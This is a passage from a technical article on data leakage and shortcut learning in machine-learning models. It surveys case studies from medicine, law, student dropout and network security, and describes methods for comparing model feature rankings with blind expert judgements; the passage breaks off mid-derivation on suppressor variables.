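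Rosset and colleagues also won a 2008 contest run by INFORMS, a society for operations research. The task was to find which hospital records had originally included a diagnosis of pneumonia. Each record had room for four diagnosis codes. The organisers deleted the pneumonia code wherever it appeared and, according to mathbabe, moved the remaining codes left to fill the gap.

The deletion left two traces. If a record was marked as concerning a medical condition but had no codes, its only diagnosis must have been pneumonia. If all four slots were full, nothing had been deleted, so the patient almost certainly did not have pneumonia (the exception is a patient with five diagnoses).

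A model could exploit these traces without anyone noticing. Rosset and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a linear model for probabilities, with the number of codes as one of its features. When they entered this number as a quantity, the predicted risk could only rise or fall steadily with it, and the AUC was 0.80. When they entered it as a category, each count had its own weight, so the model could assign a high risk to records with no codes and a lower one to the rest. The AUC rose to 0.88.

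By their analysis, the leak alone gave an AUC of 0.84, higher than the contest runner-up's 0.83. Their winning entry scored 0.88 and included a feature they had built to capture the leak. Software that constructs features automatically reached the same score without that feature, presumably because its features captured the leak in another way.

The model gave a high risk of pneumonia to patients with no recorded illness, and the direction of this effect was the clue. A ranking that shows only the size of each score would not reveal it. No feature here looks absurd, and an expert who saw the number of diagnoses near the top of a ranking would probably approve, since patients with more diagnoses tend to be sicker. Rosset and colleagues also think the jump from 0.80 to 0.88 should have raised suspicion by itself, because it came from such a small change to the model.

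### Billing codes written after the fact

Unlike contest data, hospital records can leak even when no one makes a mistake preparing them, because staff continue to add to them. Hospitals in the United States describe each stay with standard diagnosis codes, largely for billing. Staff can revise these codes during the stay and finalise them only after discharge.

Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, tested how well diagnostic codes alone could predict whether a patient would die in hospital. They used 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from one American medical centre, and left out vital signs, laboratory results and medication. Patients died in 2.0% of the admissions. The AUC was 0.976 for a logistic regression, 0.973 for boosted trees and 0.971 for a random forest. All three outperformed published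 models that could also use the rest of the record.

In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220 (a coefficient of 5.4), brain death by 113, and an encounter for palliative care by 98. The random forest ranked palliative care first and a do-not-resuscitate order second. The boosted trees, with features ranked by gain, put the do-not-resuscitate order first and palliative care fourth.

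All of these variables are relevant to death, so an expert asked only to remove irrelevant features would keep brain death. The expert also needs to be asked whether a doctor would have this information at the time of the prediction. Even then, the name of a feature may not be enough to answer the question. Acute respiratory failure, which ranked second in the boosted trees and fourth in the forest, could be the reason a patient came to hospital or could have developed a week later, and the final list of codes does not distinguish between the two.

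The code for a superficial injury to the cornea did look out of place as the 17th most important feature in the boosted trees. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians tend to record such minor problems when a patient is stable, so the code signals a low risk of death. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible, and it would make the code a proxy for the clinicians' view of the patient. An expert who asked about the code would have learned when staff write the codes, which would have given them reason to doubt every code.

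Some of the other unexpected codes may reflect only the peculiarities of a few cases. The 20 codes with the largest effects in the logistic regression included acute maxillary sinusitis, which had an odds ratio for death of 37 (95% confidence interval 12 to 112). Ramadan and colleagues describe such codes as rare diagnoses that were more common among the patients who died in this dataset.

To find out how common the practice is, the researchers reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, choosing those with the most citations per year. Of these, 92 predicted an outcome within the same admission, and 37 of the 92 (40%) used diagnosis codes from that admission as features. The documentation for both databases warns against this.

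The review did not measure how much the codes contributed to each of the 37 models. Some codes, such as those for diabetes, describe conditions that doctors would have known about from the start, and a model with many other features may depend on the codes much less than one that uses only the codes. The 40% is therefore the share of studies exposed to the problem and does not measure how inflated their results were. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that the problem is at least as common in studies of private hospital data, where the documentation is usually worse, but they have no direct evidence of this.

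### Phrases that give away a ruling

Court judgments have a similar problem, since a judge writes the account of the facts after reaching a decision. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* tested how much this matters with 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal. For each claim, a language model extracted a summary of the facts and a short description, such as "discrimination due to age", from the judgment. The tested models used both to predict whether the claimant would win, lose or get some other outcome. The prompt for the summaries was designed to exclude the outcome, but hints could remain.

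The researchers trained the models on labels from the language model DeepSeek and tested them on 1,128 claims that a human expert had labelled. The best model was a linear one whose features were the 5,000 most frequent three-word phrases. It scored 62.3 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to each of the three outcomes and penalises both missed cases and false ones. Law PhD students given the same summaries and descriptions scored about 51.

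Annotators found language that revealed the outcome in 289 of the test claims (26%). Nearly all the trained models did better on these claims than on the rest. The exception was a model that used single words, probably because it takes several words together to reveal a ruling.

To find the phrases responsible, the researchers had DeepSeek sort the 5,000 phrases into explicit leaks, implicit leaks and harmless ones, without seeing their coefficients. It marked 200 (4%) as leaks, and these were more likely than the others to have large coefficients. For example, "claimant failed to" counted strongly towards a loss, and "unauthorised deduction from" counted strongly towards a win.

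Three experiments measured the effect of the 200 phrases:

| Model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested on all phrases | 62.3 |
| Trained on all phrases, tested with the 200 removed | 60.9 |
| Retrained without the 200 | 61.6 |
| Trained on the 200 alone | 56.1 |

The last score shows that the phrases are enough for a fairly good prediction, but not that the full model depends on them. Removing them from the test texts lowered performance by only 1.4 points, and retraining recovered about half of that loss. The original model relied only slightly on the phrases and had other information that worked nearly as well.

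It is also doubtful that all 200 phrases are leaks. A law professor and a law PhD candidate independently judged a sample of 30 phrases and agreed on 73% of them. DeepSeek agreed with the candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%, about the rate expected from a coin toss. "Unauthorised deduction from", for example, is hard to classify because it closely resembles the name of a standard type of claim, unlawful deduction from wages, which a claimant would state at the outset. If such claims succeed more often than others, the phrase is legitimate information.

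The score of 56.1 supports the same conclusion. A model that got all 289 leaky claims right and guessed at the others would score at most about 54, by a rough calculation that assumes the leaks are spread evenly over the three outcomes. The 200 phrases scored higher, so either the annotators missed many leaks or the list contains a good deal of legitimate information. The study's main finding, that useful information remains after the phrases are removed, does not depend on which is true.

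### Leakage that no ranking can show

The billing codes and the giveaway phrases are what Kapoor and Narayanan call illegitimate features, as are the blood-pressure drugs in their example. UCSB Library's *Data leakage*, a lesson based on that example, opens with a question for students about what lisinopril, enalapril maleate and three other substances are. DataEval's *Data Leakage*, a page of software documentation, gives an image example in which a model uses the symbols that a camera's display has overlaid on the scene instead of the target itself.

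Illegitimate features account for only a small part of documented leakage. In the preprint of their survey, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) drew on 20 reviews covering 329 affected papers, a count they later revised. Only two of those reviews, one in medicine and one in computer security, reported illegitimate features. Most of the others reported faults in how researchers split or processed the data.

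Such faults do not put the forbidden information into any particular column, so a feature ranking has nothing to point to. They include:

- the same patient, or a copy of the same record, in both the training and the test data
- related cases on both sides of the split, such as several claims from one judgment
- scaling, filling in missing values or selecting features with the help of the test data
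- generating synthetic cases from the whole dataset before splitting it
- having no separate test data at all

When the same patients appear in both the training and test data, for instance, a model can recognise someone by a combination of age, weight and blood pressure, and recall the outcome from the training data. The importance is then spread over features that any doctor would expect to see. A patient ID might rank suspiciously high, but it is usually not among the features. Comparing the rows of the training and test data can reveal the duplicates. Ramadan and colleagues prevented the problem by excluding patients from the test data if they also had admissions in the training data, and the tribunal study kept all the claims from each judgment on one side of the split.

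In *A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework*, Shetty, Shetty and colleagues (2026) trained models to distinguish four respiratory diagnoses, including wheeze, in 1,121 children at an Indian hospital. They first replaced the names of the diagnoses in the doctors' notes with a neutral marker, but SHAP still gave unusually high importance to the notes from the respiratory examination. The researchers found that these notes contained phrases such as "wheeze present", which leaked the diagnosis, and excluded them. There may also have been a leak that the SHAP ranking could not catch.

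The other possible leak is in how Shetty and colleagues filled in missing measurements. Their formula replaces a missing value with the average among patients who have the same diagnosis. They write that the averages came only from training data, but applying the formula as printed requires knowing the diagnosis of the patient whose value is missing. Each filled-in value would then carry information about the target. This would raise the scores of ordinary clinical measurements in a ranking, especially those with many missing values. Shetty and colleagues took the high ranks of measurements such as blood oxygen and serum bicarbonate as confirmation that the model relied on clinically relevant evidence, but the ranks cannot confirm this if they applied the formula as printed.

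Reading a paper may not reveal leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined research on predicting civil wars, in which several papers had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression. None of these results held up after they corrected the leakage, and none of the errors could have been found from the text of the papers alone.

### Tracing a value to its source

To check a suspicious feature, the auditor needs to know who or what wrote the value, when the system stored it, and whether the outcome could have influenced it. The dataset rarely includes this information, so the auditor usually has to ask the people who enter the data and the people who maintain the database.

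The date attached to a value may not be the date when anyone could have used it. American hospital records, for example, mark some diagnoses as "present on admission", but under the official rules, coders assign this mark after they have assigned the diagnosis codes, so it does not show that a forecaster could have used the diagnosis at admission. Ramadan and colleagues therefore recommend relying on the time when the record system stored each value. They also advise developers to fix the moment of prediction in advance, check every candidate variable against it with clinicians' help, and publish a short statement of where each class of variable comes from and when it becomes available.

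Systems that overwrite old values need particular care. Rosset and colleagues describe a model meant to predict which companies would buy IBM products, based on each company's dealings with IBM up to a fixed date. When the developers added text from the companies' websites, they could get only the current versions. The name of an IBM product, Websphere, predicted its purchase, most likely because companies mentioned it on their sites after buying it. The developers deleted the obvious words by hand but could not rule out subtler traces of purchases.

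A study of student dropout shows that an audit can miss this kind of leak. *When Administrative Networks Fail* (Paz, 2025) used records of 1,343 engineering students in Argentina to predict who would leave. Its rule was that features could use only data from the first three semesters. The first models had a perfect AUC of 1.00, so Paz looked for features with an unusually strong link to the outcome and found two that broke the rule. One recorded whether a student had graduated. The other recorded whether the student was still enrolled after the third semester. The dropout rate was 0.0% among students still enrolled and 89.3% among the rest.

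After Paz removed both columns, the AUC was still 0.978. The top feature was now the date of the student's last activity, with an importance of 0.207, about three times that of the next feature, the date of last re-enrolment. Grade point average was far down the list at 0.019. If the university's system froze the activity date at the end of the third semester, the feature is legitimate. If the system updates the date whenever a student does something, an early date means that the student has already left, and the model is predicting the outcome from a record of it. The stated rule should exclude this, but it should also have excluded the two columns that Paz removed. Checking how the database stores the date would resolve the doubt.

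When an irrelevant feature does reveal leakage, deleting it often does not fix the problem. In the KDD Cup, the image features still identified the batches, and in the INFORMS contest the deletion itself created the leak. According to mathbabe, Perlich advised returning to the raw data, timestamping every entry and removing everything recorded after a strict cut-off just before the event. This was not possible with the INFORMS records, which lacked precise timestamps and included information that staff had added after the pneumonia began. Rosset and colleagues suggest that a forecast would have required dated entries for each patient, so that the model could use everything known up to one date to predict pneumonia within a fixed period afterwards. They also recommend that developers who cannot impose such a cut-off find out why, because they may discover further leaks in the process.

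## Comparing the model's ranking with expert judgement

Most of the leaks described so far were found because someone happened to notice something odd. A repeatable test requires the auditor to decide in advance what to show the experts, what to record, and what will count as a conflict with the model. In the simplest design, experts list the features that should matter, and the auditor compares their list with the model's ranking. This would catch a patient ID at the top, but it would miss a feature that belongs on the list and has the wrong effect in the model. Researchers have developed three methods in which experts provide more than a list.

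| Method | What the expert sees | What the auditor records | What counts as a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading learned effects | A graph of predicted risk against the values of each variable | The expert's comments on each graph | A graph that runs against domain knowledge |
| Blind rating | A description of a group of cases, without the outcome | Each expert's rating of the group's risk | A large gap between the experts' ranking and the data's |
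| Reading an imitation of the model | A small decision tree that gives nearly the same answers as the model | The expert's comments on each branch | A branch that makes no sense, or a hard task solved with very few features |

### Reading the effect of each variable

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the project decided against using the networks on patients because another of its systems, which learned rules that people could read, had found that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than the general population.

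Asthmatics with pneumonia really did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care, 25% would die without it, and 11% of all patients die. For asthmatics, the data contain only the 5% rate, so an accurate model learns that asthma predicts a lower risk of death. If a hospital then uses the model to decide whom to send home, asthmatics lose the care that kept their death rate low.

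Asthma is relevant to pneumonia, so an expert looking for irrelevant variables would leave it in. The problem is the direction of the effect, which matters only for some uses. A hospital could still use the model to forecast its total number of deaths under existing care. Held-out data from the same hospitals cannot reveal the problem either, because the association stops holding only when someone acts on the predictions.

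The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew of ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma feature and retraining, but they could not find out what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could see the asthma coefficient in that model and change it.

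Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of these patients with a model that is nearly as easy to read as logistic regression. It has the form

log-odds of death = b + f1(x1) + … + fd(xd) + a few terms for pairs of features

Each f is a curve that can take any shape and is fitted to the data. With 46 features and 10 pairs, the model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than a random forest (0.846) or logistic regression (0.843), so making it readable did not make it less accurate here.

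The expert sees one graph per feature, with the feature's values along the bottom and the risk score up the side. A rise of 1 in the score multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. Error bars show how much the curve varied when the researchers refitted the model to 100 resamples of the data. In practice, the researchers would also show how many patients have each value, how important the feature is, and links to medical reference pages.

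The asthma graph again showed a lower risk. An expert can correct this by setting the asthma term to zero or by redrawing its graph so that asthma raises the risk. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so removing one does not shift the predictions up or down overall. Deleting the asthma column and retraining would be less reliable, because correlated features such as wheezing could take over part of its effect.

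The graphs also showed suspicious patterns that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same explanation as for asthma, but did not confirm it. The odd shape of the heart rate graph led them to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Apparently, whoever recorded the data had treated these rates as normal and entered them as 0, the value for 91% of patients.

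An expert can read 56 graphs, and Caruana and colleagues recommend keeping short lists in the order experts are used to, with related measurements together. Their second model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had more than 4,000 terms. They recommend sorting the terms by importance in a model that large. Experts will then probably never see a dangerous term that has a low importance score.

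Another weakness of this method is that the expert sees the model's answer before giving an opinion. In the pneumonia data, the risk of death jumped at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may be due to retirement changing people's insurance and willingness to seek care, and the second to doctors treating patients over 85 differently, though they add that the second may be an artefact. But an expert can think of a reason for almost any curve, and is then less likely to object to it.

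### Rating risk without seeing the data

Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, avoided this problem by collecting the experts' judgements blind. They predicted death in hospital from 17 variables, using 24,508 intensive-care patients from an early release of the MIMIC database. Their model was a set of rules such as "age over 75, systolic blood pressure under 80 and coma score under 10". They fitted boosted trees, turned the path to each endpoint of a tree into a rule, and then fitted a regression that gave most rules a weight of zero, leaving 126 rules with three to five variables each.

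Fifteen clinicians then used a website to rate every rule. For each rule, they saw the typical values and ranges of the variables among the patients who met it, next to the same figures for all patients, but not how many had died. They judged whether belonging to the group would greatly lower, moderately lower, not affect, moderately raise or greatly raise a patient's risk. Clinicians took 41 minutes on average to rate all 126 rules, far less than they would need to review thousands of individual cases.

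The researchers ranked the rules from lowest to highest risk in two ways, by the actual death rate and by the clinicians' average rating. The disagreement on a rule is

ΔRank = rank by death rate − rank by clinicians

A negative value means that the clinicians thought the group was in more danger than the data suggest. (The paper's methods section gives the subtraction in the opposite order, but its results use this one.) On the whole, the two rankings agreed. Death rates rose steadily from the fifth of the rules that clinicians considered safest to the fifth they considered most dangerous. The researchers investigated the 5% of rules with the most negative values and the 5% with the most positive, 12 rules in all.

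| What the rule describes | Rules | Clinicians' estimate compared with the data | Probable source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast heart rate, very low coma score | 1 | Too high | Miscoded coma scores |
| Lower heart rate, reduced coma score | 3 | Too high | Clinicians, perhaps also the miscoding |
| Old age, otherwise fairly good condition | 2 | Too high | Clinicians |
| High blood urea or bilirubin | 4 | Too low | Clinicians |
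| High oxygen ratio | 2 | Too low | Filled-in missing values |

The coma score measures how responsive a patient is, and the lowest scores normally mean that the patient is gravely ill. Clinicians therefore rated a group with very low scores as high-risk, but the group ranked 43 places lower by death rate. The rankings differed because staff cannot assess the responsiveness of intubated patients, who have a breathing tube and are often sedated, and the database gave all of them the lowest possible score. The team that maintains the database confirmed this.

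The original data did not record intubation, so Gennatas and colleagues reconstructed it from a later release. Among patients with a coma score below 8 who were not intubated, 28% died, compared with 19% of intubated patients. The intubated group was five times as large, so the combined death rate was only about 20%, which hides the danger of a truly low score. The miscoding may also explain part of the gap in the three rules that combine a lower heart rate with a reduced coma score, although Gennatas and colleagues do not make this connection.

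The oxygen ratio compares the oxygen in a patient's blood with the oxygen in the air they breathe, and a high value is a good sign. Clinicians rated groups with high ratios as safer than they were in the data. The fault here came from the 54% of patients whose ratio was missing, because the researchers had filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. One of the disputed rules applied to ratios above 336.67, so it excluded every patient with a filled-in value.

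About 6% of the patients without a measured ratio were intubated, compared with 60% of those with one, so having a measurement was a clue to intubation. Among patients with a ratio above 336.67, 13% of those who were intubated died, compared with 4.6% of the others. The clinicians were right that a high ratio is a good sign in itself, but the rule had selected mostly intubated patients.

A comparison of feature rankings would have missed this fault. Gennatas and colleagues fitted one random forest to predict deaths and another to predict the clinicians' ratings, and the oxygen ratio was the most important variable in both. But the clinicians used the ratio as a sign of lung function, while the forest that predicted deaths used it as a proxy for intubation. The fault became visible only because the clinicians rated particular ranges of values, including one where lung function and intubation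 implied opposite conclusions about risk.

However, the clinicians seem to have been wrong on six of the 12 rules. They overestimated the danger of old age in patients who were otherwise in fairly good condition, and underestimated the danger of high urea and bilirubin, although earlier research had linked both to death. A large gap between the model's ranking and the experts' is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not show which ranking is wrong.

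### Removing the disputed rules

Gennatas and colleagues also tested whether the clinicians' ratings could improve the model. They removed the rules in stages, starting with the most disputed, and tested each version on three datasets. Every removal made the model worse on held-out patients from the original release. But removing the most disputed rules improved it on a later release of the same patients' records, in which the database team had rebuilt many variables, and on new patients from the following four years.

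After improving at first, performance fell when only the 53 rules with the closest agreement remained, presumably because the model had become too simple. Models without the more disputed rules also needed less data, with performance levelling off at about 400 training patients instead of 800. This advantage disappeared when the training and test patients both came from the later release.

Ordinary cross-validation would lead the developers to ignore the clinicians, because it tests the model on patients whose records have the same faults as the training data. Developers therefore need data from another place or period to decide how many rules to remove. All the patients in this study came from one hospital, so its results concern changes over time and in record-keeping, and provide little evidence about other hospitals.

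In *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025) tried the method at a second site. Their model predicted whether doctors would successfully remove a child's breathing tube within the next 12 hours. Twenty-five doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists rated its 46 rules. Removing the three most disputed rules lowered the AUC from 0.817 to 0.814 at the original hospital and raised it from 0.791 to 0.799 at the other. The increase was statistically significant, but Digitale and colleagues think it is probably too small to matter to patients. They had no separate data for choosing how many rules to remove, and both hospitals belong to the same medical centre.

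Digitale and colleagues' review found no major fault in the data. The most disputed rule described relatively alert children who had been intubated for 12 hours. None of these children in the training data had the tube successfully removed 12 hours later, so the model ranked their chance of success lowest of the 46 rules, while the clinicians ranked it fourth highest. Digitale and colleagues suspect that the clinicians misread the description and assumed that a doctor had already judged these children ready to have the tube removed. But the training data was misleading too, because the success rate for the same group was 20% in the test data and 40% at the other hospital.

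A larger study, *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), reports a bigger gain. Clinicians reviewed and scored 389 rules from a random forest, of which 180 were kept. The F1 score (macro-F1 for a single outcome) rose from 0.52 to 0.56 on test patients from the same hospital. On patients from another country, the final system scored 0.53 and the original forest at most 0.48. But a statistical selection step had removed nearly 90% of the forest's rules before the clinicians' review, so this comparison does not isolate what the clinicians contributed.

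### Reading a small tree that imitates the model

Neural networks do not come with graphs or rules that an expert can read. One solution is to fit a simple model to the network's answers and show the experts that model instead. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built a tool called Trustee that does this with decision trees. It works as follows:

1. Have the model label the training data, and draw a random sample of the cases.
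2. Fit a decision tree to part of the sample, using the model's answers as the target in place of the true labels.
3. Find cases in the rest of the sample where the tree and the model disagree, and add them to the data with the model's answers, so that later trees pay more attention to them.
4. Repeat this, for example 50 times, and keep the tree with the highest fidelity, meaning the closest match to the model's answers.
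5. Cut the tree down to the few branches that cover the most cases.
6. Repeat the whole process about ten times, and give the experts the tree that agrees best with the others.

The last step guards against a misleading tree. When Jacobs and colleagues ran the process 50 times without this step, most of the trees agreed closely, but a few matched the others on only about 80% of cases.

In a decision tree, the expert sees which feature each branch tests, the cut-off, and the share of cases that follow that branch. A tree that classifies nearly all cases correctly using only a few features is suspicious if the task is supposed to be hard, although the task may be easier than anyone thought. Jacobs and colleagues also plot the values of the main features so that the expert can judge whether they look like real traffic.

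Trustee, which builds a decision tree to imitate a trained model, was applied to a published neural network that detects whether internet traffic is passing through a virtual private network (VPN). The network reads the first 784 bytes of each connection, and its reported precision and recall were at least 99.9%. The tree reproduced all of the network's answers on the test data using only three of these bytes. All three came from the technical information at the start of the traffic recording, which is unrelated to whether the traffic used a VPN.

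The dataset's ordinary traffic always included a header with the machines' hardware addresses, but about 90% of the VPN traffic lacked it, so the data that followed was at different byte positions. In most VPN recordings, byte 49 gave the protocol type and was either 6 or 17. In ordinary recordings, it was part of a machine's hardware address. The tree's first test was whether this byte was 17 or less. To see the problem, someone had to be able to look up what each byte meant in each kind of file.

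The researchers then altered the three bytes in the VPN recordings to resemble ordinary traffic. If the network worked like the tree, it would misclassify all of these recordings.

| Bytes altered | F1 score of the neural network |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

The change had no effect because many bytes carried the same clue, so the network could do without these three. A tree can match a model's answers perfectly and still use different features, because features that always vary together in the data can replace one another. The tree led the experts to the right part of the recording and the right kind of fault, but it did not identify which bytes the network relied on.

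A second case shows how a tree can fail on new data. In a Heartbleed attack, someone sends a server a message that overstates its own length, and the server replies with private data from its memory. Jacobs and colleagues examined a random forest that detected several kinds of attack. The first test in its tree picked out all the Heartbleed cases by the size of the server's largest reply. An expert could reasonably approve of this test, since Heartbleed leaks data through large replies.

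When the researchers removed that feature, the forest performed almost as well using the total time between the server's replies. This time was unusually long because the attacker in the dataset had never closed the connection between messages. The researchers then generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with replies of similar size, but closed the connection after each successful one. The forest classified none of them as Heartbleed. The new attacks should still have passed the tree's first test for Heartbleed, so the forest must have depended on more than the tree showed.

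The clearest shortcut was in a model that used each of the 4,480 bits in the packet headers as a separate feature. It had an F1 score of 0.999 at telling attacks from harmless traffic. The top of its tree tested bits of the "time to live", a counter that the sender's operating system sets and each router lowers by one. In the dataset, harmless traffic came from inside the network and attacks from outside. Most attacks also came from a machine whose counter started at 64, and one type came from a machine whose counter started at 128. A network engineer would know that an attacker can use any operating system, so the counter's starting value can vary between attacks.

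Removing the counter did not solve the problem. Jacobs and colleagues kept removing prominent features and retraining until only one header field was left, and the F1 score was still 0.990. The data had thousands of features and came from one artificial set of recordings, so there was always another accidental difference for the model to use. On real traffic from a university campus, the original model's average score was 0.28.

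Collecting better data may be more effective than deleting features. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes a platform that lets researchers record new traffic after an explanation has revealed a shortcut. In its password-guessing example, attackers and ordinary users use machines in the same mix of campus and cloud locations, so a model can no longer separate them by network location.

### Ranking the data instead of the model

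A tree describes one model, and another model trained on the same data may use different shortcuts. In a study of encrypted traffic, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, therefore leave the model out. Their tool, BiasSeeker, scores each packet field by how much information it carries about the label, with a correction for matches that would arise by chance. Experts then look at the top of this ranking and sort the suspicious fields into three groups:

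- identifiers that give the label away, such as internet addresses, port numbers and server names
- fields whose absolute values identify a machine or session, such as timestamps and sequence numbers, although the differences between successive values may be meaningful
- fields that reflect network conditions or have no bearing on the task, such as the time to live and checksums

The groups need different treatment. An auditor can replace a timestamp with the time since the previous packet, which keeps the timing but removes the clue to the machine's identity. For a field in the last group, the auditor can check the expert's opinion by comparing the field's distribution across networks. TCP window size, for example, differed far more in distribution between a fast and a slow network than packet length did.

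This approach shows which shortcuts are available, but not whether a model relies on them. In one VPN dataset, blanking out two kinds of sequence number lowered a neural network's accuracy from 0.962 to 0.857, but a decision tree's only from 0.966 to 0.952. For some other fields and datasets, accuracy rose slightly.

Wang and colleagues' ranking can miss shortcuts. They argue that a shortcut must carry some information about the label, and should therefore appear near the top. But a feature that is uninformative alone can be decisive in combination with others, as in the example of the two coins, and a model can add up many weak clues that all rank low. Their method is still a quick first screen, since it reduces hundreds of fields to a list that an expert can read.

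They also warn against treating any field as a shortcut in every task. The server name is a reasonable way to identify an app but a poor way to detect malware, because malware makers can change it to avoid detection.

### A protocol for collecting expert judgements

The auditor should first tell the experts what decision the model will inform, and when and where it will be used. The asthma effect looks harmless to experts who don't know that the hospital will use the predictions to decide which patients to send home.

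The experts should then record their expectations before anyone shows them the model's ranking. Neither Gennatas and colleagues nor Digitale and colleagues compared blind ratings with ratings by clinicians who had seen the results, so there is no measure of how much blinding helps. It costs little, though, and it leaves a dated record that nobody can adjust later. For each feature or group of related features, the form should ask:

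- whether the value will be available when the model makes its prediction
- how much the feature should matter, with "not at all" as a possible answer
- whether higher values should raise or lower the prediction, and whether this changes anywhere in the range
- whether the relationship should hold at other sites and in later years
- the reason, in a sentence

"Don't know" should be a separate answer. Both rating studies used a five-point scale on which the middle option meant no effect, so a clinician who was unsure had no other suitable answer. Importance should also be rated on a separate scale from risk. In the study by Digitale and colleagues, the experts largely agreed that one rule made no difference to a child's chances, the closest they could come to calling it irrelevant. Ranking the answers by risk put the rule 32nd out of 46, which looks like a moderately favourable opinion.

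For cases already described, the completed form might look like this:

| Feature | Experts' expectation | What the model learned | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient ID | Should not matter | Strong effect | Importance |
| Asthma | Matters, raises risk | Lowers risk | Direction |
| Oxygen ratio | Matters, higher is safer | Ranked first, but values just above the average are riskier than expected | Shape |

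If the form had asked only about importance, the patient ID would have been the only flag.

Several experts should fill in the form independently. If ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.8, the average of 15 ratings has a standard error of about 0.2. With 126 rules spread evenly over three points of the scale, that error corresponds to about nine places in the ranking, so gaps of more than 40 places are well beyond chance. With only three experts, it would correspond to about 19 places. At least one expert should know how the data were produced. Clinicians could tell from their own knowledge that something was wrong with the coma scores, but the database team had to confirm what it was.

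The auditor should also report how far the experts agree on each item. Digitale and colleagues divided each gap in rank by the standard deviation of the ratings, so that a gap counts for more when the experts agree with each other, though they can still share a mistake. One rule with a gap of 9 places and a standard deviation of 0.29 scored 31, higher than another with a gap of 22 places and a standard deviation of 1.06, which scored 21. It makes sense to publish the gap and the standard deviation as well as the ratio, since a small standard deviation can make a minor difference look serious.

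Panel members may disagree for good reasons. When Digitale and colleagues used only the ratings of senior doctors, 3 of the 11 most disputed rules changed. Nurses and respiratory therapists see different parts of a patient's care, so averaging the ratings can hide an objection that only one of them would know to raise. The auditor should read the written reasons for an outlying answer before discarding it.

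The auditor should fix the threshold for a flag before comparing the experts' answers with the model. Gennatas and colleagues investigated the most extreme tenth of their 126 rules, which is a sensible way to limit the work. But this threshold produces about 12 flags whether the data contain no faults or 50, so the number of flags doesn't measure the model's quality. With a fixed criterion, such as any effect whose direction contradicts at least three-quarters of the experts, an audit can find nothing to flag. The auditor then takes each flag to the people who know the data and runs the follow-up tests that can confirm or clear it.

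## Why an accurate model may weight a variable unrelated to the target

An accurate model may have good reason to give a large weight to a variable that experts correctly consider unrelated to the outcome. This happens with suppressor variables, which carry no information about the target but help the model remove noise from a feature that does. On the experts' form, a suppressor would get the same flag as the patient ID ("should not matter", "strong effect"), although the two need opposite treatment.

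The simplest example, which appears in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), has two features:

- x1 = s + d
- x2 = d

In this example, a model has to predict a signal s from two features, x1 = s + d and x2 = d, where d is noise unrelated to s. On its own, x2 is useless for predicting s, and x1 gives only a noisy version of it. But x1 − x2 equals s exactly, so the best model gives the two features weights of 1 and −1.

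*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model can predict the disease better if it adjusts each reading for the patient's age. The model then gives age a substantial weight, even though the disease is equally common in old and young patients.

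The target and the noise both affect x1, so x1 is a collider. x2 and the target are independent across all cases but dependent among cases with the same x1, because if x1 is high and x2 is low, the high value must come from the signal rather than the noise. A confounded feature, by contrast, predicts the target on its own. The mark on an X-ray predicts illness because the hospital affects both the mark and the chance that the patient is ill.

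### The Gaussian case

In practice, x2 usually measures the noise imperfectly. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive what happens then. The target y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are

- x1 = y + n1
- x2 = n2

where n1 and n2 are normally distributed noise, independent of y. Let both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8.

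**Weights.** The best guess of n1 from n2 is 0.8·n2. Subtracting it from x1 gives

x1 − 0.8·x2 = y + (n1 − 0.8·n2)

so the best weights are in the ratio 1 to −0.8. (In general, the second number is −c·s1/s2, where c is the correlation and s1 and s2 are the standard deviations of the noise.)

The remaining noise has a variance of 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, so its standard deviation is 0.6. The model predicts y = 1 if the result is positive, and it makes a mistake only if the noise exceeds 1 in the wrong direction. With x1 alone, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the model is right in 84.1% of cases. With both features, a mistake requires noise of more than 1/0.6 = 1.67 standard deviations, and the model is right in 95.2% of cases.

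**Permutation importance.** Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues scale the weights so that their squares add up to 1, which gives w1 = 0.781 and w2 = −0.625. The expected squared error is

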